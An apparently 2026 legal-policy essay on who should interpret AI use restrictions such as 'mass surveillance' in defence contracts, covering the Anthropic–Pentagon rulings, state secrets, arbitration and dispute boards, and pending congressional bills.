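Before 2026 a developer might have argued that the two meanings of "surveillance" were a hidden ambiguity of this kind. That argument would be hard to make now that the dispute has been widely reported. If the Pentagon drafts a ban on "surveillance" and a developer signs without asking whether it covers analysis, the developer will probably be bound by the Pentagon's interpretation. The same goes for "appropriate human oversight" in Google's reported agreement, if the Pentagon wrote those words.

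Requesting clarification in writing takes a developer little effort, and a clear reply would be excellent evidence later. But developers may now hesitate to ask the Pentagon questions, since the Department cited an Anthropic executive's question about an operation as one reason for excluding the company. That question came long after signing, and a request for clarification during negotiations should look less alarming.

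### Agreements outside the procurement rules

Many defence AI deals use "other transaction" agreements instead of ordinary procurement contracts. Congress lets the Pentagon sign these agreements for research and prototypes, and sometimes for production afterwards, to attract companies that find the normal rules too burdensome. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was one of these, and OpenAI had received a similar award the month before.

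The Contract Disputes Act doesn't govern these agreements, so the parties have to write their own disputes procedure. Commonly, the people running the project try to settle the matter first, and a senior agency official decides if they fail. Some clauses make that decision final as far as the law permits, a term close to the one in *Moorman*. Courts have decided few cases on how much finality the law permits here. The Court of Federal Claims can probably hear a claim that the government broke such an agreement, but a developer would have less precedent to rely on than under the Act.

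A developer with some bargaining power could use the same freedom to its advantage. It could negotiate for someone outside the agency to decide disputes, or for a deadline for an answer. It could also reverse the duty to keep performing, so that the agency has to pause a disputed use, except in an emergency, until someone has ruled on it. A developer that accepts the disputes clause in the agency's template gives up these options.

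### Two rulings on the government's response

Anthropic's lawsuits used none of these routes because they challenged the company's designation as a supply chain risk. In California, the government argued that Anthropic could sue for breach of contract, and that this and other later remedies gave it a fair enough hearing. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, holding that the government had shown no urgent reason to act before hearing from the company.

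Her judgment of 27 August and the D.C. Circuit's of 25 September involved different statutes, and they disagreed about more than the statutes:

| Issue | Judge Lin, on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the supplier might do | Sabotage or subvert a system, which means covert acts | Also "otherwise manipulate" a product, with or without bad motives |
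| Milder measures | Nothing in the record shows that Hegseth considered any | Hegseth could prefer a clean break to a slow inquiry into every use |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | The chance it had afterwards was enough |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

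Congress passed Section 3252 when it was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Judge Lin thought it had nothing to do with a supplier that openly insists on particular terms. The Department could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement, with Anthropic's help. She also found that the Department had broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, produced the assessment instead, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

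The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Judge Lin disagreed, partly because the Department had worked under the restrictions for two years. The government's lawyers had also written that the danger of Anthropic altering a model existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have protected the company. She gave judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, but not on its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers or its claims against some of the agencies. The Department could still buy its AI elsewhere.

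Much of the D.C. Circuit's decision depended on the verb "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. "Deny" meant only declining to grant or allow. Training a model to refuse certain tasks fits those definitions whatever the developer's motives. Judge Katsas wrote that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the fullest report of the opinion.

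The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote kill switch, but it was concerned about new versions of Claude, because Anthropic shapes each one through training and the Department can't keep using old models forever. It also relied on occasions when restrictions built into Claude had stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Both points are about Claude's training, not the wording of the contract.

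Judge Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress had meant subversive acts carried out by deception. She argued that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Department finds unreasonable becomes a certain risk rather than a possible one. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In her view, the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

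Bot Mutiny also reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The two courts can therefore both be right about the definitions, but their findings about why the government acted are incompatible, since one found retaliation for speech and the other an ordinary disagreement over a contract.

### What neither court decided

Neither court interpreted "mass surveillance" or "lethal autonomous warfare". Both accepted that the restrictions existed and that the Department objected to them, and considered only how the government could lawfully respond. The D.C. Circuit came closest to interpreting the restrictions when it mentioned the dispute over the overseas operation, but it didn't say who was right. The Department therefore benefited from the unclear wording without having to defend its own reading.

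Later developers cannot cite either case on what the words mean, but the September ruling may still affect who interprets them. If suppliers risk exclusion whenever they enforce their own reading, many will accept the customer's, even when the contract gives the customer no special authority. The Department would then have something like the power that Congress took away from officials in 1954, but based on the threat of losing all defence business.

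The ruling can be read more narrowly. The company in the case had refused a term the Department considered essential, and it trains its model to refuse some tasks. A developer that keeps its service running while it asks a board what "surveillance" covers is not denying the Department anything. The duty to keep performing, otherwise awkward for developers, might then protect them from the label, though nobody has yet tested this in court.

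The September ruling may not last, since Anthropic's petition for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Judge Lin's ruling. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, contrasts the majority's reliance on a dictionary with what Congress said about the threats it had in mind. Morse predicts a rehearing because, in three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive.

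The government's appeal of Judge Lin's March injunction has been before the Ninth Circuit since 2 April. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that both sides had asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Secret evidence

A judge may be unable to decide what a classified system was doing because the government withholds the evidence. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after an Air Force bomber crashed and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Court accepted the Air Force's claim that the accident report was too sensitive to release, and never looked at it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance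 failures and contained little that seemed sensitive.

The most relevant contract case is *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). The Navy had cancelled a stealth aircraft, the A-12, because two contractors were badly behind schedule, and it demanded about $1.35 billion back. The contractors replied that the government had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. A court couldn't test that defence without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court therefore left both sides where they were on the day they went to court, so the Navy didn't recover its money and the contractors got nothing more.

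That was rough but fairly even-handed when both sides wanted money. But if a developer sues to enforce a use restriction against classified surveillance and the judge leaves the parties where they were, the agency presumably continues the surveillance.

Judges have several ways to avoid this. The simplest is to rule on what the words mean without examining the facts of the operation. A board could decide whether "surveillance" includes the analysis of purchased location records without learning whose records an agency had bought, or why. The agency would still have to apply the ruling honestly to its secret projects, but it could no longer rely on a definition a judge had rejected.

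If the facts do matter, a court can seal the file, close the hearing and show the evidence only to lawyers with security clearances. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets judges replace secret documents with unclassified summaries. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some national-security surveillance, routinely interprets surveillance law in secret. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint cleared outside lawyers to argue against the government, and the government has had to review the court's significant opinions for release.

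Courts have also developed rules for companies and groups that the government labels as threats. Judge Lin relied on D.C. Circuit cases about alleged terrorist organisations and a supposed Chinese military company. Those cases generally require the government to disclose its unclassified evidence in advance and let the accused organisation reply in writing, unless it can show a particular need to act urgently. Section 4713 cases have a similar arrangement, in which judges may privately read classified material that the supplier never sees.

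The weakness of private reading is that nobody is there to point out a mistake. Judge Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Department's basic misunderstanding of its technology if anyone had asked. A developer whose staff and lawyers hold clearances is better placed to point out mistakes, although the government still decides which secrets they need to know. Secrecy is sometimes less of a problem than it sounds. The California case concerned a designation that supposedly protected the military's most sensitive systems, yet the government filed its whole administrative record on the public docket.

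### Deference to the government's judgement

Judges may hesitate to overrule the military even when they have all the evidence. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchases during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all, according to Bloomberg Government. In their September opinion, they cited the need for "more deference" in assessments of national security.

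Judge Lin also accepted that the government deserves deference on such questions. But she quoted the Supreme Court's view that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role" and found no basis for suspecting sabotage even under the most deferential review.

The deference in both cases concerned a prediction about whether continuing to use Claude was dangerous. Judges have good reason to trust officials more than themselves on that. They have much less reason to defer on whether "surveillance" covers the analysis of bank records, because interpreting contracts is a judge's job and the agency is only one of the two parties to the contract. Judges might still defer somewhat on questions of meaning. For example, a judge deciding whether a human operator had "appropriate" control over a weapon would probably listen closely to officers about what is practical in combat.

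The way a restriction is drafted can also invite courts to defer to the government. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves, but under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) they may still accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons depends partly on Department policy. A Pentagon directive isn't quite a regulation, but the government could ask a judge to treat it like one and accept the Pentagon's reading of it. The government would have a harder time making that argument about the word "tracking" in the March amendment, because it is an ordinary English word in a contract that both sides signed.

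## The case for an arbitrator or a standing neutral body

Most disputes about a use restriction reach a judge late, and judges may defer to the customer when it is an army. The parties can instead name in the contract an arbitrator or panel that belongs to neither side and has no stake in the answer. They can also pick members who already hold security clearances and who understand both language models and intelligence work, which few judges do.

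A panel can also rule before a use begins. Federal courts won't advise on a project that may never happen, but a contract can authorize a panel to do so. An agency that wants to use a model to analyze purchased location records, for example, could get a ruling before it starts.

### Four kinds of neutral decision

The main designs differ in who appoints the decision-maker, what the decision binds, and how much of it a court can reopen:

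| Design | Who appoints | What binds | What a party can challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitration | The parties, or an arbitration institution if they can't agree | The award, permanently | In the US, corruption, bias, serious unfairness or an arbitrator who exceeded the powers granted, but not an ordinary mistake about what the contract means |
| Expert determination | The parties, or a professional body they name | The expert's answer, if the contract makes it final | Usually only fraud, bias or an answer to the wrong question |
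| Standing dispute board | The parties jointly, at the start of the contract | Each decision, until an arbitrator or court revises it | Everything, because the later tribunal considers the dispute afresh |
| Advisory-ruling service | A lawmaker, an industry group or the parties | Often nothing, though the service may protect people who follow its advice | Little, since a party that disagrees can take the dispute elsewhere |

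Arbitration is the riskiest way to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, because a court won't overturn an arbitrator's reading just for being wrong. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the Supreme Court let an arbitrator's reading of a contract stand because he had at least tried to interpret it. The Court wrote that such a reading holds "however good, bad, or ugly". An arbitrator who decided that "surveillance" excludes analysis could settle the point for the life of the contract, even if a judge would have read the word differently.

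Parties often use expert determination to value shares or verify accounts. It would suit a technical question, such as whether an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike can realistically catch the model's mistakes. It would suit a dispute over the meaning of "mass" less well, because expertise in machine learning doesn't settle what the word means.

The Federal Election Commission answers American campaigns' questions about specific planned activities, normally within 60 days, and anyone who follows an answer in good faith is safe from penalties. However, the commission lost its quorum in 2025 and could no longer issue opinions, so any standing body needs a way to fill empty seats. A body can also combine binding and advisory powers. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, issues binding rulings on individual posts and makes policy recommendations that the company can decline.

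### What builders do

Since 1998, British builders have used rulings that bind immediately but not permanently. Under *Part II Construction contracts* of the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, either party to a building contract can refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The contract must provide a timetable for getting the dispute to an adjudicator within 7 days of a party giving notice, and the adjudicator then has 28 days to decide. The party that referred the dispute can allow another 14 days, but a longer extension needs both sides' agreement.

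The adjudicator must be impartial but may investigate the facts and the law without waiting for the parties to present them. Both sides must follow the decision until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement finally resolves the dispute. If a contract doesn't meet these requirements, a statutory scheme supplies the missing procedure.

The first court case under the Act was *Macob Civil Engineering Ltd v. Morrison Construction Ltd* (Dyson, 1999). An adjudicator had ordered Morrison, the main contractor on a shopping development in Wales, to pay its groundwork subcontractor, Macob, about £302,000. Morrison refused, arguing that the adjudicator had treated it unfairly and that his decision didn't count until an arbitrator had confirmed it was valid. The judge, Dyson, rejected this argument because it would let any loser avoid paying by alleging unfairness. He acknowledged that many people would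 call the timetable "unreasonably tight, and likely to result in injustice". But Parliament must have known that, and it had left arbitration and the courts available to correct mistakes later.

The system is popular. Nazzini and Godhe (2024), in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, counted a record 2,264 referrals in the year to April 2024. Just over half of the practitioners they surveyed said that none of that year's adjudicated disputes had gone on to court or arbitration. The specialist construction court has fully enforced the adjudicator's decision in 77% of its 219 reported judgments on enforcement since October 2011. Those judgments cover only contested decisions, so the overall rate of compliance is probably higher. When the court did not fully enforce a decision, it was mostly because the adjudicator had lacked jurisdiction or been unfair, so judges do now check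 for some of what Morrison alleged.

Cases often run past the 28-day limit. Only 16% of practitioners said 28 days was the typical length, while 48% said 29 to 42 days and most of the rest said longer. A developer and an agency that copied the British deadline should probably expect to wait about six weeks.

They would also be copying a system built to settle disputes about money. In the same survey, 63% of practitioners named technical claims for unpaid bills among the most common disputes, and only 3% said that their typical case involved no claim for money. A court can order the money returned when an adjudicator wrongly orders a payment, but if a panel wrongly permitted an agency to profile two million people, no later ruling could erase what the analysts had learned.

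Large international construction projects often use a standing board to handle disputes. FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, publishes standard contracts for such projects. Under the 2017 edition of its main building contract, the parties jointly appoint one or three board members at the start and split the cost. The board visits the site regularly, so it knows the project before anyone complains, and it can give informal advice if both sides ask.

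If a dispute becomes formal, the board has 84 days to decide, and both parties must promptly comply with its decision. A party that objects must give notice within 28 days, or the decision becomes final. If it gives notice and the parties can't settle, international arbitrators can reconsider the whole dispute. A board like this could suit an AI contract well, because its members could watch analysts use the model long before any dispute over what "surveillance" means.

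The weak point is enforcement. Lord Justice Coulson, in a judgment quoted in King's College London's *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (2022), called British adjudication "the only game in town" for most construction disputes, partly because a specialist court enforces decisions within weeks. A FIDIC board's decisions are often backed only by the contract. In November 2008 one board decided that PGN, Indonesia's state-owned gas company, owed a contractor about $17 million. PGN refused to pay, and the contractor needed two arbitrations and several rounds in the Singapore courts before the Court of Appeal, in May 2015, upheld an award enforcing the decision. FIDIC has since rewritten the clause to make enforcement easier.

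### A clause for an AI contract

An AI contract could borrow the builders' procedure, with changes for secrecy and for harm that money can't repair. The core of it might look like this:

1. Either party may ask the panel whether a planned or current use falls under a restriction. Asking is not an accusation of breach and never suspends the service.
2. The panel has three members with the necessary clearances, who serve fixed terms from the day of signing. Each party picks one from an agreed list. An outside appointing body picks the chair and fills any seat that stays empty for 14 days.
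3. The customer keeps logs of its use and shows the panel whatever records the question requires. The panel does not pass them to the developer.
4. The panel rules within 28 days, or 42 in a complex case. Until then, the customer does not begin a new use that is in dispute, unless a named senior official certifies that waiting would endanger lives.
5. The ruling binds both parties until a court revises it, and a court may enforce it in the meantime. A customer that follows the ruling in good faith is not in breach if the court later disagrees.
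6. Within 60 days, the panel publishes its interpretation and its reasons, leaving out classified facts and trade secrets.

The first item would make a question like Anthropic's about the Maduro raid an ordinary step under the contract. The fifth item gives the customer a reason to ask too, because it protects a customer that follows the answer. Without that protection, an agency would do better to keep quiet about a project that might not be allowed if no one else knew about it.

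Clearances are harder to arrange. The government grants them, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one. The Pentagon could therefore remove an awkward panel member by withdrawing a clearance. An agreed list of people already cleared, such as retired judges and former inspectors general, makes this harder, and the appointing body could choose the replacement. But a government determined to obstruct the panel could still do so.

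Some of the logs may already exist, because Claude Gov's monitoring software records risk scores that a cleared panel could review. The panel could answer other questions without logs. A one-paragraph description of the project would be enough for it to decide whether "surveillance" covers the analysis of purchased records, though it would have to trust the customer to describe the project accurately.

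The fourth item departs furthest from normal government contracting because it reverses the duty to keep working under the agency's reading. Most surveillance projects can be delayed six weeks without serious harm, but people can't regain their privacy once they are in the database. The emergency exception covers Michael's hypersonic missile, and an official who invokes the exception must sign a statement that the panel can review afterwards. Uses already under way would continue until the panel ruled, so a developer couldn't shut down a working system just by asking a question.

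A customer may still find the pause hard to accept, in which case the developer could give it up and keep the rest. The developer would lose some protection in the first six weeks of each disputed project, but would still get a ruling from someone other than the customer.

### Who has proposed outside review

Most proposals for outside review of AI are about whether a model is safe, not what a customer's contract allows. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) that governments license private regulators, which AI companies would then have to hire. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a similar idea, called "independent verification organizations". California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified by such a body some protection in lawsuits.

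A licensed verifier of this kind could also handle contract questions, since it would already have technical staff and access to the developer. But its usual task would be to test a product against a standard, so it would need a new mandate and the customer's consent before it could decide whether an agency's project counted as mass surveillance. Neither Anthropic nor the Department of War appears to have publicly proposed a neutral interpreter during their dispute.

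The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might look like a step towards an arbitrator or standing neutral body. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the two-page document: a company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors.

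The auditors' task is narrow. Under the accord's terms, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Those controls track the models' capabilities and alignment in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and should stop models from hacking into other systems. The quoted terms don't mention customers' contracts, surveillance or the interpretation of usage policies.

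"Areas like" leaves room for a company to add surveillance to the list. An auditor could then test whether a filter works "as intended," but that would only show whether it catches the prompts the company wants it to catch, not whether the company's interpretation is right.

The signatories have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Stan also lists Emil Michael as a vice chair of the government task force that agreed the dates.

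Some of the arrangements with outside evaluators are still useful models for a panel. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, although in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. If companies can show outsiders their most sensitive research, commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for refusing a panel. These arrangements don't give outsiders access to the customer's side, where the disputed use takes place.

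Finding people both sides consider neutral may also be difficult. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk. The Pentagon would probably object to a panel drawn mainly from those evaluators, and Anthropic to one made up of former defence officials.

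### Can a federal agency agree to this?

Federal agencies may agree to binding arbitration under the conditions in 5 U.S.C. § 575. Both sides must consent, and their written agreement must state a maximum award. Before an agency uses binding arbitration, its head must consult the Attorney General and issue guidance on when it is appropriate. An agency can't require a supplier to accept arbitration as a condition of a contract, but the section doesn't prevent a supplier from proposing it.

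A neighbouring provision, § 572, directs agencies to consider avoiding such procedures in several situations, including disputes that need an authoritative precedent, raise significant questions of government policy, seriously affect people who aren't taking part, or call for a full public record. A dispute over mass surveillance could fit all four.

These rules discourage binding arbitration of use restrictions but don't forbid it. The Justice Department concluded in 1995 that the Constitution doesn't generally prevent agencies from accepting binding arbitration. The requirement to set a maximum award is awkward for a ruling that only interprets a word, but the parties could presumably set the maximum at zero dollars.

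It's less clear whether § 575 applies to a ruling that binds only until a court revises it. An agency's lawyers might treat the model clause as binding arbitration and insist on the formalities. An advisory panel would avoid most of the problem. The agency could promise to give written reasons whenever it departed from the panel's advice, which would at least create evidence for a later court. Private customers don't face this obstacle because American courts readily enforce arbitration agreements between businesses.

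### Repeat players

A neutral decision-maker who hopes for more work may favour the party most likely to provide it. Alexander Colvin, in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011), examined 3,945 cases that employees brought against their employers before the American Arbitration Association. Employees won about 21% of the cases that reached an award. They won less often, and received less money, against employers with several cases. Large employers may have better lawyers and defend themselves better. But employees also did worse when the same arbitrator handled more than one case involving the same employer, which is harder to explain by the quality of the employer's defence.

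Experienced parties can gain an advantage in arbitration even when no one is corrupt. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) examined roughly 9,000 disputes between investors and brokerage firms. Although both sides chose from randomly generated lists, arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 40% more likely to be selected than those who tended to favour consumers, apparently because the firms knew whom to strike off.

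British adjudicators arouse similar suspicions. In a King's College London (2022) survey of 257 people involved in adjudication, 40% had suspected at least once that an adjudicator was biased. Most of them attributed the bias to the adjudicator's relationship with a party or its representatives, and 44% of respondents said adjudicators rarely or never disclosed such connections, according to the law firm Beale & Co. KHL's *Adjudication in construction* fairly points out that the survey asked whether people had "ever suspected" bias. Someone who has been through a hundred cases may well have had one bad experience.

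The Pentagon and a large AI developer would both use arbitration repeatedly, so neither would have the advantage that an employer has over a sacked worker. A small company would be at greater risk if it accepted a developer's standard terms and then faced a panel that the developer had used fifty times. Fixed terms for panel members, full disclosure of their past work and an outside body to assign cases would all help. Published decisions would also help, because a newcomer could look up how each member has ruled. People in a surveillance database would not be represented in either case, but a panel could reduce that problem by inviting an advocate with a security clearance to argue for a strict reading.

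### Secret rulings and military questions

Privacy attracts businesses to arbitration. In the King's College London survey, 58% of respondents opposed publishing adjudicators' decisions, while 30% favoured publishing them with redactions, as Singapore does. A secret ruling on "mass surveillance" would be much more troubling than one on a late payment. The public couldn't tell what the government had permission to do, and other developers would keep agreeing to the same wording without knowing how a panel had interpreted it.

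Publishing the interpretation without the operational facts would solve much of the secrecy problem. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency whose members hold clearances, did something similar in 2014 when it examined the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records. In a public report, a majority concluded that the statute the government relied on didn't authorise the programme. The board also shows the danger of letting a government control appointments. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members, which left it without a quorum.

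The Pentagon is most likely to object that a panel would let outsiders decide military questions. But officials who answer to voters would have agreed to both the panel and the restriction, and the Pentagon could still carry out a forbidden project without that developer's model.

The objection is stronger when the disputed words call for military judgement. Whether a human has "appropriate" control over a drone swarm depends on jamming, reaction times and how tired the operator is likely to be. A panel that includes a retired commander could handle that question better than most judges, but the other two members could still outvote the commander. While a pause lasts, the panel also holds a temporary veto over a project that the Department may consider urgent. The Department can override that veto under the emergency exception only by claiming that lives are at risk, so officials might be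 tempted to claim that too often. The parties could instead limit the panel to surveillance disputes and let the customer interpret the weapons restrictions first, with a court reviewing that interpretation afterwards.

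## The case for settling the meaning by statute or regulation

A judge or arbitrator who interprets "surveillance" in one contract settles its meaning only for the parties to that contract. Tillipman argues that contracts are the wrong place to settle such questions. She calls the current American approach "regulation by contract". Each agreement is made without prior public debate and binds only its signatories, who can later narrow its limits. When OpenAI and the Pentagon changed their surveillance terms in March 2026, the public found out from an internal memo that Sam Altman posted on X. Tillipman concludes that these questions "deserve answers from Congress and the courts".

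An American's protection now depends on which company's model an analyst uses. OpenAI's amendment covers commercially acquired data, but the reported wording of Google's contract doesn't mention it. A customer that dislikes one supplier's limits can also move to another, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do after Microsoft cut off its services. A law that binds the Department of War applies whichever model the department uses.

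Such a law would also change what existing contracts permit. Once Congress bans a use, that use is no longer lawful, so an "any lawful use" clause would no longer allow it. The Pentagon could keep its clause, and Anthropic would get much of what it had asked for.

Amodei partly shares this view. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes him as writing that if AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up", which would make Anthropic's restriction a stopgap. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that a democracy shouldn't leave these rules to either the Pentagon or a company. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the Pentagon already had enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons, and attributed the dispute largely to "personalities and politics".

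The executive can rewrite its own policy. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), he also told the Pentagon in that memorandum to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A statute would override the new directive wherever the two conflict.

### Four American proposals on surveillance

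Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June. In the House, Representative Valerie Foushee proposed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would add limits to the annual defence bill. All four would restrict only the Department, so they would not affect the FBI or a private data company.

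Suppose a defence agency buys a year of location records for two million phones in the United States and has a model work out who visits whom. The proposals would treat the project differently:

| Proposal | What the Department could not use AI for | Would it stop the project? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slotkin | "Monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people in the US without an "individualized, articulable legal basis" | Probably, since the agency can hardly have an individual reason for each of two million people | Introduced in March |
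| Gillibrand | Collecting or analysing information about Americans in the US in order to track them, map their contacts, score them or build files on them | Yes, unless an exception applies, such as one for counterintelligence | Sent to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June |
| Coons and Reed | Monitoring, tracking or profiling people in the US without a warrant, with an exception for activities that follow "applicable provisions of law" | It depends on how a court reads the exception | Introduced in June; the committee used much of it in the Senate's defence bill |
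| Foushee | Domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it, or that would break the Privacy Act or a named Pentagon directive | It depends on whether police would need a warrant to use purchased records, which is an open question | Submitted to the House Rules Committee in June |

All four are clearer than "mass surveillance". Each explicitly covers profiling or analysis, so the Department couldn't argue that surveillance ends once the data has been gathered. The Slotkin and Coons–Reed bills also apply regardless of where the data came from, so they cover purchased records. The bans protect individuals too, so nobody has to decide how many people must be affected for surveillance to count as "mass".

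The bills differ in whom they protect. The Slotkin and Coons–Reed bills cover a foreign student in Ohio but not an American living in Paris. Gillibrand's main ban covers neither, because it protects only "United States persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) who are in the country. Foushee's definition covers both.

A larger problem is that the Coons–Reed exception could be read to exempt either only activities that some law authorises or anything that no law forbids. On the second reading, the agency could go ahead with the phone records whenever buying them was legal, and the warrant requirement would have almost no effect. A judge would resist that reading because courts try to give every part of a statute some effect, but a Pentagon lawyer approving the project might not. The sponsors' summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator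 Chris Coons, 2026), describes a ban on warrantless monitoring and doesn't mention the exception.

Gillibrand's bill is far more detailed, but it is also ambiguous. It lists six forbidden purposes. The last is selecting someone for investigation, and it ends with an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has a documented basis. If the exception applies only to that purpose, as the layout suggests, military investigators with a warrant could not use AI to map the contacts of a soldier suspected of murder. They could if the phrase "such activity" in the exception refers to the whole list.

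In all four proposals, the Department interprets the ban first. Gillibrand's bill gives the Secretary 180 days to write the regulations. It also requires an official at least as senior as an under secretary to approve this kind of analysis before operational use, and the Secretary must normally notify Congress 15 days ahead. These steps would create records and make someone answerable, but everyone who approves the project works for the Department, which is the customer. None of the proposals sets up an outside body to interpret the ban, so a neutral reading would have to come from a judge, either in a lawsuit or, under the Coons–Reed bill, when the Department applies for a warrant.

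### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The weapons provisions rely heavily on a phrase from Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

The Coons–Reed bill tries to supply a definition by dividing weapons into two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to people if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. But the definition doesn't specify how much judgement a human must exercise at either level. The Senate committee's version is more concrete. It requires operators to be able to supervise and stop a system, and it requires records of how the system selected its targets.

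If a statute uses a word like "appropriate", courts may leave much of its meaning to the Pentagon. Judges now interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves, but in *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency some flexibility. A numerical requirement would leave less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" so that operators have time to think before they approve a strike, Axios reported. That rule would be easy to apply, although an officer could still wait the required time and approve a strike without thinking about it.

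Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement, whereas Gillibrand's definition requires a weapon to "select and engage" them. Because of the "or", Schiff's definition arguably includes a system that only identifies targets for a human to choose from.

Gillibrand's bill would ban autonomous weapons, with listed exceptions. Emil Michael told Anthropic that this approach could never work. The exceptions cover supervised systems that protect staffed installations and crewed vehicles from sudden attack, and the "interception of surface-to-air missiles". They may not cover defence against a hypersonic missile aimed at a city, which is close to Michael's own test case. The Secretary could ask Congress to authorise a further system, and the bill sets deadlines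 to speed up the vote. Congress would then decide individual cases itself, but only before the Department fields a weapon, since no legislature can vote during an attack.

The Coons–Reed bill clearly exempts supervised systems that intercept sudden attacks from its review requirements. It would also exempt some weapons that no human continuously monitors, if the Secretary finds them safer than the alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. That veto might not survive a legal challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress can't overrule the executive by itself, and a single committee has a weaker claim to that power.

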